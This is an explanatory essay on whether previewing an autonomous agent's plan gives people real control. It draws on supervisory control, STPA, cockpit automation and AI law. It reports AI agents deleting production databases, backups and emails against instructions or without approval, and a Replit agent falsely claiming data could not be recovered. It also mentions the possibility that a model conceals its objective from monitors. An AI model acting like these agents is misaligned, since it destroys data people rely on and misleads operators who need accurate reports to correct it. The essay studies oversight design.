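# Inspecting an autonomous agent's plans before it acts, as a basis for human control

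## What is an agent's plan, and what makes it inspectable?

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that chooses and carries out a series of actions towards an objective without a person specifying each step. Current examples include programs that write and test software, sort a mailbox or run laboratory equipment. One proposal for keeping people in control of agents is to have an agent show its plan before it acts, so that somebody can read the plan and reject it. How much control this gives depends a good deal on what counts as a plan, and some capable agents do not have one.

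In an invented case, a company's monthly cloud storage bill has grown, and an engineer tells an agent to cut it. The agent lists what the company stores, works out which items cost most, and drafts a plan with four steps: remove duplicate files, compress old logs, move rarely opened files to a cheaper class of storage, and delete every backup more than ninety days old. The last step would save the most money, but it would also destroy the only copy of some customer records. Somebody deleted those records from the live database by mistake last spring, and nobody has noticed yet.

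The engineer is the operator, the person responsible for the agent's conduct who can approve, change or stop what it does. The objective is whatever the operator has told the agent, or a programmer has built it, to achieve, which here is a smaller bill. The company also wants to lose no records, so the deletion serves the objective but goes against what the company wants. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, distinguish the operator from the delegator, the person or institution that grants the agent its objective and its authority to act. In the storage case, the company is the delegator and the engineer acts on its behalf. The customers whose records are at stake have neither role.

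### Plans and policies

A plan is a representation of what an agent intends to do, and in what order, that exists before the agent acts. A policy is a rule that picks the next action from the current situation. An agent can act without a plan, but every agent has a policy in this broad sense, because something has to determine what it does next.

*Penguins Can Make Cake* (Chapman, 1989) describes a program, Blockhead, that shows the difference. Blockhead copies a stack of lettered blocks on a simulated table, for instance one that spells "fruitcake". Its visual system keeps a handful of movable markers on points in the image, and a circuit of 152 logic gates directs the markers and moves the blocks. One marker sits on the block to be copied next. The circuit has the visual system find another block with the same letter, clears away anything on top of it, puts it on the growing copy and moves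 the first marker up by one block. When that marker lands on empty space, the copy is complete. Chapman showed Blockhead solving a problem with 45 blocks, which allow about 10^56 arrangements, and it acts correctly in all of them.

Blockhead has no list of future moves and, apart from its few markers, no model of the table. An operator who asked for its plan could get only the circuit diagram. The diagram is a complete account of how Blockhead behaves, so a patient reader with an accurate description of the table could work out every move it would make, but this would be the reader's own prediction. The circuit has only 152 gates, which makes this feasible. Predicting the actions of a large neural network on a company's live data by reading the network is hopeless. An operator could run it on a copy of the data first, but the results would be only as reliable as the copy is accurate.

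Even where a plan exists, it may only loosely determine the agent's actions. *What Are Plans For?* (Agre and Chapman, 1989) contrasted the view that a plan is a program to be executed with the view that it is a piece of communication, used like instructions in ordinary language. Chapman favoured the second view for people, because much of the work of using a plan lies in figuring out how its text applies to the situation at hand, so the plan can be far simpler than the activity. But an inspector can learn less from a simpler plan about what the agent will do. As a program, "Delete old backups" would specify which files to delete. As an instruction, it lets the agent decide later what counts as old and what counts as a backup, so an engineer who approves it has not approved a specific set of files. Plan adherence, the degree to which an agent's actions match the plan it showed, therefore needs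 to be measured.

### Supervisory control

Long before language models existed, engineers used the term "supervisory control" for directing a machine without operating it. Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, trace the term to the resemblance between a person in charge of automated equipment and a boss in charge of staff. The boss gives general directions, which the staff turn into detailed actions before reporting back in summary. The examples of the time were power plants, aircraft, undersea vehicles and factory robots.

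Thomas Sheridan, the engineer most closely associated with the idea, divided the supervisor's work into five functions. In the later wording that Tsamados, Floridi and Taddeo (2024), in *Human control of AI systems*, reproduce, the supervisor

- plans what task to do and how to do it,
- teaches the computer that plan,
- monitors the automatic action to detect failures,
- intervenes in an emergency or once the machine has reached its goal, and
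- learns from the experience.

The list of functions varies slightly between versions. The 1984 workshop report uses "instruct" where the later version uses "teach". *Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control* (Sheridan, 1984) lists six functions, including a separate one for discovering that the machine has failed or finished.

In all these versions the human supervisor does the planning, with or without help from the computer, and then hands over the instructions. Because the supervisor made the plan, they have little reason to inspect it. An autonomous agent takes over much of the planning. The operator supplies an objective and the agent works out the steps. Inspecting the plan before the agent acts brings the person back into the planning stage, now to review a plan the agent wrote.

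Human review can also come later. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, place planning and teaching before the agent acts, monitoring and intervening while it acts, and learning from the logs afterwards. Their example is an agent that handles dozens of items of a research leader's correspondence an hour. If the leader has to approve every message, the agent saves no work. They propose that the leader set rules beforehand, including when the agent must stop and ask. This is a different kind of advance control from reading a plan for each task.

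An older scale of automation, by Sheridan and William Verplank, distinguishes more sharply between involving a person before an action and informing them afterwards. As Tsamados and colleagues describe it, at level five of ten the computer selects an action and carries it out if the human approves. In the storage case, the backups stay until the engineer says yes. This is an approval step, a point at which the agent must stop until a person accepts what it proposes. At level six the computer informs the human in plenty of time to stop it. The agent might delete the backups on Friday unless the engineer objects, so a missed email would count as consent. At level seven the computer does the whole job and then informs the human, so the engineer learns of the deletion afterwards. Tsamados and colleagues note that the scale has lost favor even with its authors, partly because nobody has good guidance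 on applying it to particular settings, but these three levels are still useful for distinguishing approval from notice.

Watching an agent while it works suits harms that build up slowly, but deletion is fast. In April 2026 a coding agent at PocketOS, whose software handles reservations and payments for car rental firms, deleted the company's production database and its backups with a single request to the storage provider, Railway. The deletion took nine seconds, according to the founder's account in the AI Incident Database (2026). No human monitor could have stepped in in that time. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* reports that Railway's interface asked for no confirmation and that the backups sat on the same volume as the live data. Railway later helped the company recover.

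### How a language-model agent works

The PocketOS agent, like most of the agents people now argue about, was built around a language model. A language model is a neural network that takes in text and produces more text, a fragment at a time, and by itself it can do nothing else. The surrounding software, which engineers call the harness, turns it into an agent.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness first assembles a prompt containing general instructions, a list of available tools (including one that runs commands on the computer), a note on permissions, and the user's request. The model responds with either a final message or a request to use a tool. If it requests a tool, the harness runs it, adds the output to the end of the prompt, and sends the whole prompt back to the model. The cycle repeats, possibly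 hundreds of times, until the model produces a final message.

The model produces text requesting an action, and the harness performs it, so the model never accesses a file directly. The harness can therefore include an approval step that holds a request until a person approves or rejects it.

Each request also depends on what came back from the one before. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the documentation for a rival coding agent, gives the example of fixing a failing test: run the tests, read the error, search for the relevant files, read them, edit, run the tests again. Neither the model nor anyone else needs to have written that sequence down at the start. In its simplest form, such an agent takes in the text so far and outputs the next action, which makes it closer to Blockhead than to a planner. The PocketOS deletion seems to have been a response to a problem the agent met partway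 through other work, so a plan written at the start would probably not have included it.

Developers add plans on top of this loop. Codex has a built-in tool that the model uses to record a task plan and update it as it works. Claude Code has a plan mode, a setting in which the agent explores and proposes a plan without editing the user's source files. The difference matters to an operator because a plan that the model can update at any moment serves only as a progress report unless something stops the work while a person reads it.

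The model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when a long session approaches that limit, the harness replaces the earlier conversation with a summary. Anthropic warns that detailed instructions from early in the conversation may be lost in the process, so a plan the operator accepted in the first few minutes is at risk.

### Three places where a plan can be found

The oldest kind of machine plan is a data structure stored separately from the machinery that executes it. A planning program takes a description of the starting situation, a goal, and a set of permitted actions with their effects, and searches for a sequence of actions that leads from the start to the goal. Because the plan is stored separately, the operator can read the same plan that the machine will run. A second program can also check it, for example by rejecting any deletion of a file that has no other copy.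 But the check is limited to what the description contains, so if nobody recorded which backups hold unique records, it will not catch a step that deletes one of them.

Language models write plans in prose, either as a proposed plan for the operator or as a chain of thought, which the model writes for its own use while working towards an answer or an action. The chain of thought may contain considerations that the proposed plan leaves out, so some developers monitor it for signs of misbehaviour. Both are easy to read, but neither controls the agent in the way a stored program controls a machine. The text affects later actions only so far as the model, processing it again on the next turn of the loop, continues in line with it. The operator also may not see the whole chain of thought. In the exchange that Bolin prints, Codex receives a readable summary of the model's reasoning and an encrypted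 block that OpenAI's servers can decrypt.

The third place a plan can exist is in a neural network's activations, the numbers it computes between its input and its output. A model may work through several steps in its activations without writing any of them down, which researchers call latent reasoning. Any plan there is closer to the cause of the action than any text is, but an operator would see long lists of numbers, and turning those into something a person can judge is a separate research problem.

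### Five conditions for control

An inspectable plan is one that a person can read, understand and reject before the agent carries it out, and that the actions then follow. That definition packs in five conditions:

1. The plan exists before the first consequential action.
2. The operator can understand it.
3. It omits nothing that matters to the decision.
4. The actions will follow it.
5. The operator has the time and the authority to refuse.

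Software can enforce the first of these and part of the last by holding every risky request until someone answers, but no harness setting can guarantee the other three.

The word "consequential" matters in the first condition because an agent nearly always takes some action before it has a plan. The storage agent has to list the files before it can propose anything, which does no harm. Some changes are also harmless because they can be undone. Claude Code, for example, saves a copy of each file before editing it, so the user can go back. According to Anthropic's documentation, these checkpoints don't cover actions on databases and other remote systems, a group that includes the backups in the storage example. If the agent deletes the first batch and then asks the engineer to approve the plan, the request comes too late for that batch, though the engineer can still save the rest.

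Now suppose the plan arrives in time but consists of 1,400 storage identifiers, each with a code for the operation to perform. The engineer clicks "accept". This creates a record of who accepted the plan, which may help in assigning blame later but doesn't protect the customer records.

A shorter version might read "remove redundant data, saving $9,000 a month". The engineer understands every word and approves, but the plan they approved is milder than the one the agent will run. The second and third conditions conflict here. Sheridan and Hennessy wanted a system to provide all the information appropriate to a decision "but no more", in the most understandable form. That requires knowing beforehand which facts matter, and when the agent writes the summary, it decides which facts the engineer can consider. The agent may also leave out a fact unintentionally, because it never found out that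 the old backups hold the last copy of anything. Even a full and candid plan would then omit the decisive fact, and the engineer would have to think to ask about it.

If the fourth condition fails, the plan is only a prediction of what the agent will do. The agent planned to move the backups to cheaper storage, but it lacked a permission it needed, so it deleted them to save the same amount. A prediction that is usually right is still useful to the engineer, but it gives less assurance than a commitment.

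Finally, the engineer must be able to refuse the plan in practice. If the agent posts its plan at two in the morning and proceeds after ten minutes, or if the finance director has already signed off on the plan over the engineer's head, the engineer has been warned but cannot stop the deletion. At most, they might manage to copy the backups somewhere safe before it runs.

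## Why would human control depend on seeing a plan before it is carried out?

People may understand what a machine is doing only after it has finished, when their criticism can no longer have any effect. The mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) made this argument in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, noting that machines already worked much faster than people at some tasks. He was disputing the view that people can always step in and change course because nothing comes out of a machine that people have not put in.

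Wiener's evidence was modest and came from checkers programs of the time, which could learn from past games how much weight to give different features of a position. After ten to twenty hours of learning, they could beat their programmers with tactics the programmers had not foreseen. Wiener expected that learning machines might one day decide when to launch weapons. They would have to learn from war games, because a real war fought for practice could wipe out humanity. If the scoring of the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win on points even if the country did not survive.

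An off switch gives an operator control only if the operator knows when to use it. Wiener compared an operator without this knowledge to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles work but who cannot stand because the patient cannot sense the body's position. In another of Wiener's examples, the owner of an automated bottle factory sets it to produce as many bottles as possible and goes bankrupt on unsold stock before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. The factory runs slowly enough for the owner to have months to intervene, and the owner lacks only the information that it should be stopped.

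For machines whose action is "so fast and irrevocable" that people cannot step in, Wiener advised making sure that the machine's purpose is the one people really want, and not "a colorful imitation of it". Nobody yet knows how to do that reliably. Inspecting plans in advance, which Wiener did not propose, is meant to give the operator information early enough to intervene if the purpose is wrong.

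### From the objective to the harm

The objective given to a present-day agent states only a small part of what people want from it. A company that tells an agent to "cut the storage bill" also wants to keep its customers' records and obey the law on how long it must hold them, along with much else that nobody would write down because a human colleague would already know it. A longer instruction helps, but the list has no natural end, and people think of many items only when something threatens them. Wiener illustrated this with W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", in which a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death in a factory accident, an outcome few people would think to rule out when making a wish.

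With a weak agent, the gap between objective and intention does little damage, because the agent knows few ways of reaching the objective and the operator has probably thought of them all. A capable agent is useful because it searches more widely; if it could only use means its operator had foreseen, it would be little better than a script. But an agent searching for ways to cut a storage bill finds the old backups as well as the forgotten duplicate files, and deleting either lowers the bill.

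The next step in the argument is that an agent's means appear in its plan before the agent uses them. This is true of an agent that writes down its steps and then follows them, but not of Blockhead, Chapman's block-copying program, which has no plan, or of an agent that improvises a deletion halfway through another job. Advance inspection can help only where this step holds, and whether it holds varies more from system to system than for any other step.

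Finally, some harm cannot be undone, so the operator cannot rely on reviewing the agent's actions afterwards and fixing any mistakes.

Together, these steps imply that an operator who reads the plan can compare the agent's chosen means with everything the operator cares about, including things left out of the objective. This relies on the unstated premise that people recognise a bad means more easily than they can list bad means in advance. The premise is plausible, since an engineer who would never have thought to write "keep any backup that holds the only copy of a record" might well object on reading "delete every backup more than ninety days old". It is weaker when the harm depends on a fact that nobody knows, such as that the live database lost records last spring.

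### Correcting before and correcting after

Most everyday control works by correcting afterwards. A thermostat turns on the heating after the room has cooled a little. This has an advantage over reading plans, because the controller responds to something that has happened instead of trusting a forecast. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop as sensing what is going on, deciding what to do about it and intervening, repeated until the goal is reached. The loop works if the information arrives in time for intervention to help.

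A person who sees what an agent is doing only after it starts to act sometimes has too little time to intervene. Calvert, Johnsen and George (2024), in *Designing automated vehicle and traffic systems towards meaningful human control*, cite research finding that a driver needs between two and 26 seconds to take back control of an automated car. At 100 kilometres an hour, the car travels between about 56 and 720 metres in that time. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, make the more general point that when events move too quickly for people to react, they have to act on predictions, and they may predict a fast and complex AI system badly. Seeing the system's plan beforehand gives them a better basis for those predictions.

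Advance inspection would not help in the car, though, because a car that waited for the driver to read and accept its decision to brake would crash. Inspection suits work that can wait to start but is fast once it does, and a lot of what software agents do is like that. The storage agent's deletion may take seconds, for example, but it can wait until the engineer has read the plan. If the agent's changes save $9,000 a month, each day of waiting costs about $300.

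Suppose nobody reads the plan, and a customer asks for an old record in June. The engineer searches and finds that the only copy was in a backup the agent deleted in May. The engineer now understands exactly what was wrong with the fourth step, better than any plan could have shown. That knowledge will improve the next instruction, but it won't recover the customer's record.

### Control in safety engineering

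Safety engineers have a more exact account of why a controller needs information. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for finding out how a system could cause harm before it does. Leveson and Thomas (2018) explain in *STPA Handbook* that it treats safety as a problem of control, whereas older methods looked mainly for parts that might break. In one of their examples, the pilot of a navy aircraft carried out a planned test by aiming at the aircraft in front and firing a dummy missile. The software was designed to substitute a different missile if the chosen one was badly placed. An antenna was in the dummy's way, so the software fired a live missile instead. Every part worked as designed and the pilot's order was reasonable, but apparently nobody involved knew that the software could switch missiles.

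The analysis has four steps, which the storage case can illustrate:

1. Name the losses to prevent and the dangerous states that lead to them. The loss is a customer's record, and the dangerous state is one in which the agent can delete a backup holding the only copy.
2. Draw the system as a set of feedback loops. The engineer instructs the agent, the agent changes the storage, and reports come back.
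3. Find the control actions that would be unsafe. Approving the deletion is one, and so is stopping the agent a minute too late.
4. Work out why somebody might take them. The engineer approves because they believe the live database is complete.

The belief in the last step is part of what STPA calls the process model, the controller's beliefs about the thing it controls. Leveson and Thomas describe the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft whose software had to shut off the descent engines on landing. The legs produced false signals as they unfolded, so the software registered a landing and cut the engines 40 metres above the ground. Cutting the engines would have been the right action if the spacecraft had been on the ground. Thomas (2024), in *STPA Introduction*, uses a thruster controller with the same false belief to show how a controller can choose sensibly and still cause an accident.

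*STPA intro* (Thomas, 2018) describes a process model as covering both the present state of the system and the ways that state can change. An operator can learn the possible changes for an ordinary machine from a manual, but with an agent they depend on what the agent decides to do, which the operator can learn from a plan. A plan helps less with the operator's beliefs about the present state, such as the engineer's belief that the database is complete.

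Barrett and colleagues apply the method to AI and list ways the human controller's understanding can be wrong. For example, the controller may believe that training optimised the system for an objective X, when the developers' imperfect specification actually optimised it for a slightly different X′ and no test before release distinguished the two. A plan could reveal the difference if it contained a step that makes sense only for X′. It would not reliably do so if the system had learned to conceal its objective, a possibility they also list.

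STPA implies that a controller needs an accurate enough picture of what it controls, but it does not show that the controller needs to see plans. The controller can get that picture in other ways, and some forms of control work with a less complete one. Leveson and Thomas interpret control broadly, to include physical barriers, interlocks, procedures, regulation and even insurance. A rule in the storage software that blocked the deletion of any last copy would protect the records even if the engineer did not know what the agent intended.

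### When a review is worth its cost

An illustrative calculation, with invented figures, shows how the argument depends on its parts. Let p be the chance that a plan is harmful, v the chance that the harm is visible in the plan, d the chance that the reviewer then notices it, and L the loss that nobody can recover afterwards. The value of a review is

p × v × d × L − the costs of reviewing.

Any harm the agent causes by departing from an accepted plan counts as invisible, so v depends on how reliably the agent follows the plan as well as how complete the plan is.

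Suppose one plan in fifty is harmful (p = 0.02), the harm always shows in the plan (v = 1), the reviewing engineer catches it six times in ten (d = 0.6), and the loss is $50,000. A review then saves 0.02 × 1 × 0.6 × $50,000 = $600 on average. The engineer's fifteen minutes, at $80 an hour, cost $20. If the engineer also mistakenly rejects 5% of good plans, and each mistake costs $100 (roughly eight hours' delay to a saving of $9,000 a month), that adds 0.98 × 0.05 × $100 = $4.90. The total cost is $24.90 and the net gain is $575.10.

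| Case | Average loss avoided | Cost of review | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting figures | $600.00 | $24.90 | +$575.10 |
| Harm visible in only 4% of harmful plans | $24.00 | $24.90 | −$0.90 |
| Loss repairable for $500 | $6.00 | $24.90 | −$18.90 |
| One plan in 10,000 is harmful | $3.00 | $25.00 | −$22.00 |

The break-even value of v is 24.90 ÷ 600, or about 4%. On these figures, a plan is worth reading even if it usually doesn't reveal the harm, because the loss is so large compared with the cost of 15 minutes of someone's time. The size of the loss matters just as much, and with everything else at its starting value, review costs more than it saves when L falls below $2,075. If the company can restore the records for $500, the engineer would do better to skip the review and restore them when needed.

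The harmful plans that a reviewer approves matter more for control than the averages, which hide them. Over 1,000 tasks, the starting figures give twenty harmful plans. The reviewer stops twelve and approves eight, and also rejects 49 acceptable plans. The company saves $600,000 but still loses $400,000, so a review can be well worth its cost and still leave the operator with much less than control.

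The formula has limits. It assumes that rejecting a bad plan prevents the whole loss, but the agent may propose another bad plan. It also assumes that d stays the same however many plans the reviewer has read that day. Finally, it requires putting a price on the loss, which is reasonable for a storage bill but much harder for the damage from a missile.

### Does meaningful human control need a visible plan?

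The phrase "meaningful human control" became prominent through the debate about autonomous weapons, and a 2015 open letter from scientists and entrepreneurs called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond such control. In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for people to remain in control of an autonomous system, which they called tracking and tracing.

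A system meets the tracking condition if its behaviour responds to the relevant reasons of the relevant people. According to Baum and colleagues, a system tracks a reason if it would have behaved differently had the reason been different. Some reasons concern the immediate action, while others are the broader aims behind it. A self-driving car may respond perfectly to the reasons for slowing down now or yielding to this pedestrian, but not to the passenger's wish to get home safely rather than quickly. Similarly, the storage agent might obey an instruction not to delete anything less than ninety days old, but fail to respond to the company's reason for keeping backups.

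Tracking concerns what a system does over a range of circumstances, so a system with no plan can satisfy it. Blockhead tracks the wish for a copy of the stack because it builds something different when the stack is different. An agent that writes clear plans can fail if those plans stay the same when the reasons change. Still, a visible plan offers an easy way to check. The engineer could mention that a customer is suing over last year's records and see whether the agent drops the deletion from its plan. If the deletion stays in, the engineer has found a failure without losing any data, but its removal would show only that the agent passed in this one case.

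The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing or operating the system to understand what it can do and that they may have to answer for it. A designer can understand both without seeing the plan for any particular task. As Calvert and colleagues stress, neither condition requires a person to have direct operational control, so neither requires a person to approve each action. They also describe accidents with systems that automatically hold a ship in position, where the problems included poor training and a poor understanding of the whole system. They regard this as a weakness in tracing.

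Requiring someone to approve a plan can help with tracing, because it puts a particular person in a position to know what is about to happen. It can also make the tracing condition seem met when it isn't, as with the engineer who clicked "accept" on 1,400 storage identifiers.

### What the law requires

Two of the best-known legal texts on human oversight also do not require plans. Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, and it does not apply yet. A 2026 amendment postponed the rules to 2 December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses that includes biometric identification, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). An agent that tidies up a company's storage would probably fall outside both groups.

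The consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, monitor it, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and halt the system with a stop button or something similar. The article does not mention plans. Its rules on interpreting and disregarding output would cover an agent whose output was a proposed plan, but it does not require providers to build agents that way.

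One paragraph of the article requires a check before action. When a system identifies someone remotely by their face or other biometric data, the organisation using it may not act on the match until two competent people have separately confirmed it. National or EU law can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum. The two people check a finding rather than a system's planned steps. A general rule also requires oversight to be in proportion to a system's risks and autonomy. A regulator could reasonably read that as calling for approval before an irreversible action, since the power to reverse an output is little use once the data is gone, but the article does not say so explicitly.

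American policy on autonomous weapons comes slightly closer. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* quotes an official description of "appropriate" as "a flexible term", with no fixed level that suits every case. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that in June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee endorsed a draft defence bill that would put the same wording into law.

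Most of the directive's advance checks apply to the weapon as a type. Senior officials must approve many autonomous weapons before formal development and again before the military fields them. When used, a weapon must complete its engagements within limits of time and area that match the operator's intentions. If it cannot, it must break off or get further input from the operator. The interface must also be easy for trained operators to understand, for example by clearly indicating which actions the system will perform. Neither text comes closer than this to requiring that people see in advance what a machine will do. A fixed description of an operating mode, such as a statement that the system will fire on incoming missiles, could probably satisfy this requirement without any plan for a particular attack.

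Operator-supervised weapons that defend ships and bases against sudden attacks do not need the senior review, provided they do not select people as targets. Such attacks leave no time for anyone to read a plan. The directive does not apply to autonomous cyber capabilities, so it does not cover a software agent on a military network.

### Control without reading plans

The chief executive of a large company reads almost none of its staff's plans, but few people would say that the chief executive has no control. Baum and colleagues summarise Peter Drucker's classic management advice as setting goals and constraints beforehand, leaving people alone while they work, and assessing the results. Economists who study delegation assume that the person in charge knows less than the person doing the work, and look to authorised actions, reports and constraints to compensate. Barrett and colleagues point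 out that engineers have already used STPA, a hazard analysis method, on systems in which one executive controls an organisation of thousands, which is in a sense far more intelligent than the executive.

Chin and colleagues give this position a theoretical basis by defining control as the ability to set plausible goals and reliably achieve them. This requires the ability to set and change goals, a working feedback loop, enough capacity to deal with obstacles, and subsystems whose goals fit the overall one. They do not list reading plans as a requirement, and they argue that people could stay in control of what they care about without directly controlling AI systems.

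Someone who took this view would limit the storage agent's permissions, try it on a copy of the data, check the results and keep a way to stop it. They would have a strong argument for ignoring the plan, because it is the agent's own account of what it will do, whereas the storage software enforces permissions whatever the agent writes. The calculation also supports their position. The average loss per task is $1,000 without any safeguard and $400 with a review of the plan. A setting that keeps deleted files for thirty days could bring it close to $10 by turning most $50,000 losses into $500 repairs, and it works even when the engineer is tired. With that setting in place, reviewing the plan costs more than it saves.

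This reply holds for a large share of what agents do. When someone can name the dangerous action beforehand, or when damage shows up in time to repair it, a limit or an undo function works better than having a person read the plan. A programmer whose agent edits a separate copy of the code, and who tests the result before using it, gains little safety from reading the plan first.

Permissions can't block a harmful action without also blocking a useful one when both need the same permission. An agent that removes duplicates must be able to delete files, so it can also delete a last copy. Narrower permissions would solve this if somebody knew which files mattered, but in the storage case nobody does. Keeping deleted files for thirty days helps only if somebody misses them in that time, and a customer may not ask until June for a record deleted in early May.

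Checking the results has a similar weakness. People test for what they thought to ask for, so a smaller bill and a working website would both count as success. This is the problem of X and X′ again, and the engineer would learn of the difference only when a customer calls. Like Wiener's factory owner, the engineer could stop the system at any time but would have no reason to do it.

The comparison with managers also leaves out why they can let employees act without checking their plans. Baum and colleagues argue that employees absorb what an organisation cares about from training and daily contact, and that a manager can ask them "do you see why this matters" and correct a misunderstanding. An AI agent has no such history in the organisation, and a conversation may not change how it behaves. They overstate the contrast a little. Language models pick up many ordinary expectations from their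 training text, and a current model would probably answer the manager's question well. But it would still have no information about what happened to this company's database last spring. Employees might not know either, but they work slowly enough for a colleague to ask what they are doing, and they can lose their jobs over a mistake.

Organisations that delegate freely still tend to insist on advance approval for commitments they cannot take back. A board that never looks at how the sales team spends its week will expect to see the terms of a merger before anyone signs it, and a city that lets builders choose their own tools will want the drawings before they pour the concrete. The analogy with managers therefore supports inspecting irreversible steps and leaving the rest alone. In the storage case, the engineer could read only the step that deletes the backups, as long as something more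 dependable than the agent's own judgement has marked that step as irreversible.

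## What goes wrong when operators cannot see what a system intends?

Airline cockpits provide the longest record of people supervising machines whose next move they could not foresee. Earl Wiener, a human-factors researcher, watched crews when automated flight control was new to airlines. The crews wanted to know what the automation was doing, why, how they had got into that situation and what it would do next. Seeing a plan would answer the last question most directly.

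*Human factors of advanced technology (glass cockpit) transport aircraft* (Wiener, 1989) reports on three years of research with Boeing 757 crews at two US airlines. The pilots were generally enthusiastic about the aircraft. But according to *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application* (Sarter and Woods, 1993), about 55% of those with more than a year on it agreed that the automation still surprised them, and about 20% agreed that they did not understand all its modes and features.

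### Surprises in the cockpit

The surprises came from the flight management system, a computer that can fly a route without further instruction once pilots enter the route with target altitudes and speeds. The system's mode is a setting that determines which targets it pursues and how. Pilots select modes, but the system also changes mode by itself, for example when the aircraft reaches a target altitude or its speed leaves the safe range. Mode confusion occurs when a pilot is wrong about which mode the system is in.

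Sarter and Woods sent a questionnaire to 887 Boeing 737-300 pilots at one airline, asking them to describe surprises they had experienced. Only 135 replied, and pilots who had been surprised may have been more likely to answer, so the survey is better evidence of what goes wrong than of how often it does. In 25 reports, pilots could not visualise the descent path the computer had calculated, so they could not always anticipate what the aircraft would do to stay on it. Another 28 concerned mode changes that nobody had commanded.

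In one case, air traffic control told a crew to level off at 29,000 feet instead of the planned 31,000, and the crew did not update the cruise altitude stored in the computer. When the aircraft reached the point where their display showed the descent should begin, it stayed level and slowed from 280 to 190 knots while the pilots worked out why it had not descended. When they started the descent themselves, the computer took the aircraft down at 6,000 feet a minute to get back to its path, which set off an alert at air traffic control.

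The aircraft did not follow the plan these pilots had in front of them. A clearer view of it would probably not have prevented the surprise, though a warning that the stored altitude would block the descent might have. A drawing of the descent path seems an obvious remedy for the pilots who could not picture it. Uncommanded mode changes are harder to address because they depend on conditions that may never arise. A plan that lists the intended steps leaves out these changes, so the pilot has to know the rule that triggers them.

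Sarter and Woods then used a simulator to test what 20 airline pilots knew. Fourteen had flown the 737-300 in service, and six were about to finish training for it. Each flew an hour-long trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco while an instructor played the other pilot and air traffic control and asked questions. Fewer than six of the 20 had difficulty with routine tasks such as changing the route.

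Just before take-off, the instructor asked the 20 pilots how they would abandon the take-off at 40 knots. Until the aircraft reaches 64 knots, the automatic throttle keeps pushing the engines towards take-off thrust, so if a pilot only pulls the thrust levers back, they will advance again. Sixteen pilots left out disconnecting the automatic throttle, and only three of those realised their mistake when the instructor asked about it directly. Some argued afterwards that they could have held the levers back by hand. Sarter and Woods doubted this, since a pilot who does not expect the levers to move is unlikely to be ready to hold them. Only five pilots correctly predicted both mode indications that appear during the take-off run, and three predicted neither.

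What the pilots said they would do may differ from what they would do on a runway. Sarter and Woods also didn't give any of them a display of the automation's next actions, so we don't know how much one would have helped. But these pilots had full authority to stop the aircraft and a working way to do it, and most of them described a procedure that the automatic throttle would have undone.

### Two shootings by Patriot batteries

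Patriot is an American air-defence system whose computer tracks and classifies incoming objects. Depending on its setting, it either recommends firing and waits for its crew to decide, or fires by itself. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to base in Kuwait, killing both people aboard. Less than two weeks later, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

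The British inquiry into the first shooting found that the battery's computer had misclassified the Tornado as a missile homing in on the battery's radar, and that the aircraft's friend-or-foe signal had not got through. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired. They knew what the system proposed to do and why. A more visible plan would not have saved the Tornado, because both the computer and the crew had misidentified it.

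The second shooting looks more like mode confusion. In the usual account, the computer had misidentified the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile, and the crew brought their launchers to readiness, meaning only to prepare, but the system was set to fire automatically and did so. A notice that readiness would trigger a launch might well have changed what the crew did, even if they too had believed the aircraft was a missile.

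Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, argues that a person who must authorise each shot acts as a natural fail-safe. This arrangement did not save the Tornado, but much of Scharre's argument concerns what happens after the first error, when the person can stop the weapon before it does further damage. An autonomous weapon could keep engaging the wrong targets until it ran out of ammunition.

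### Two deletions

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an application with a coding agent from Replit. After nine days, according to SaaStr's account, the agent deleted the live database, which held records on 1,206 executives and about as many companies. SaaStr had told it eleven times, in capital letters, to change nothing. The agent then falsely said that the data could not be recovered. Lemkin recovered it manually, Fortune (2025) reported.

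SaaStr thinks the biggest problem was that Replit used one database for both testing and live data, which SaaStr had not realised. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced separate databases, better ways of restoring data, and a planning-only mode.

As with the PocketOS deletion, a plan drawn up at the start is unlikely to have included this deletion, which by SaaStr's account followed database queries that returned no results. If Replit's software had held the command for approval, Lemkin would almost certainly have refused, having already forbidden any change. But the same software could have enforced the ban without showing anyone a plan. SaaStr doubts that a planning-only mode would enforce a freeze on changes. Confining the agent to a separate test copy of the database would have protected the records whatever the agent intended.

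In the other deletion, the user had asked for a plan. In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, connected OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to her inbox. She told it to suggest what it would archive or delete and to do nothing until she approved, according to the posts that Willison (2026) reproduces. The inbox was so large that the harness had to compress the conversation, which removed her instruction, and the agent began deleting emails.

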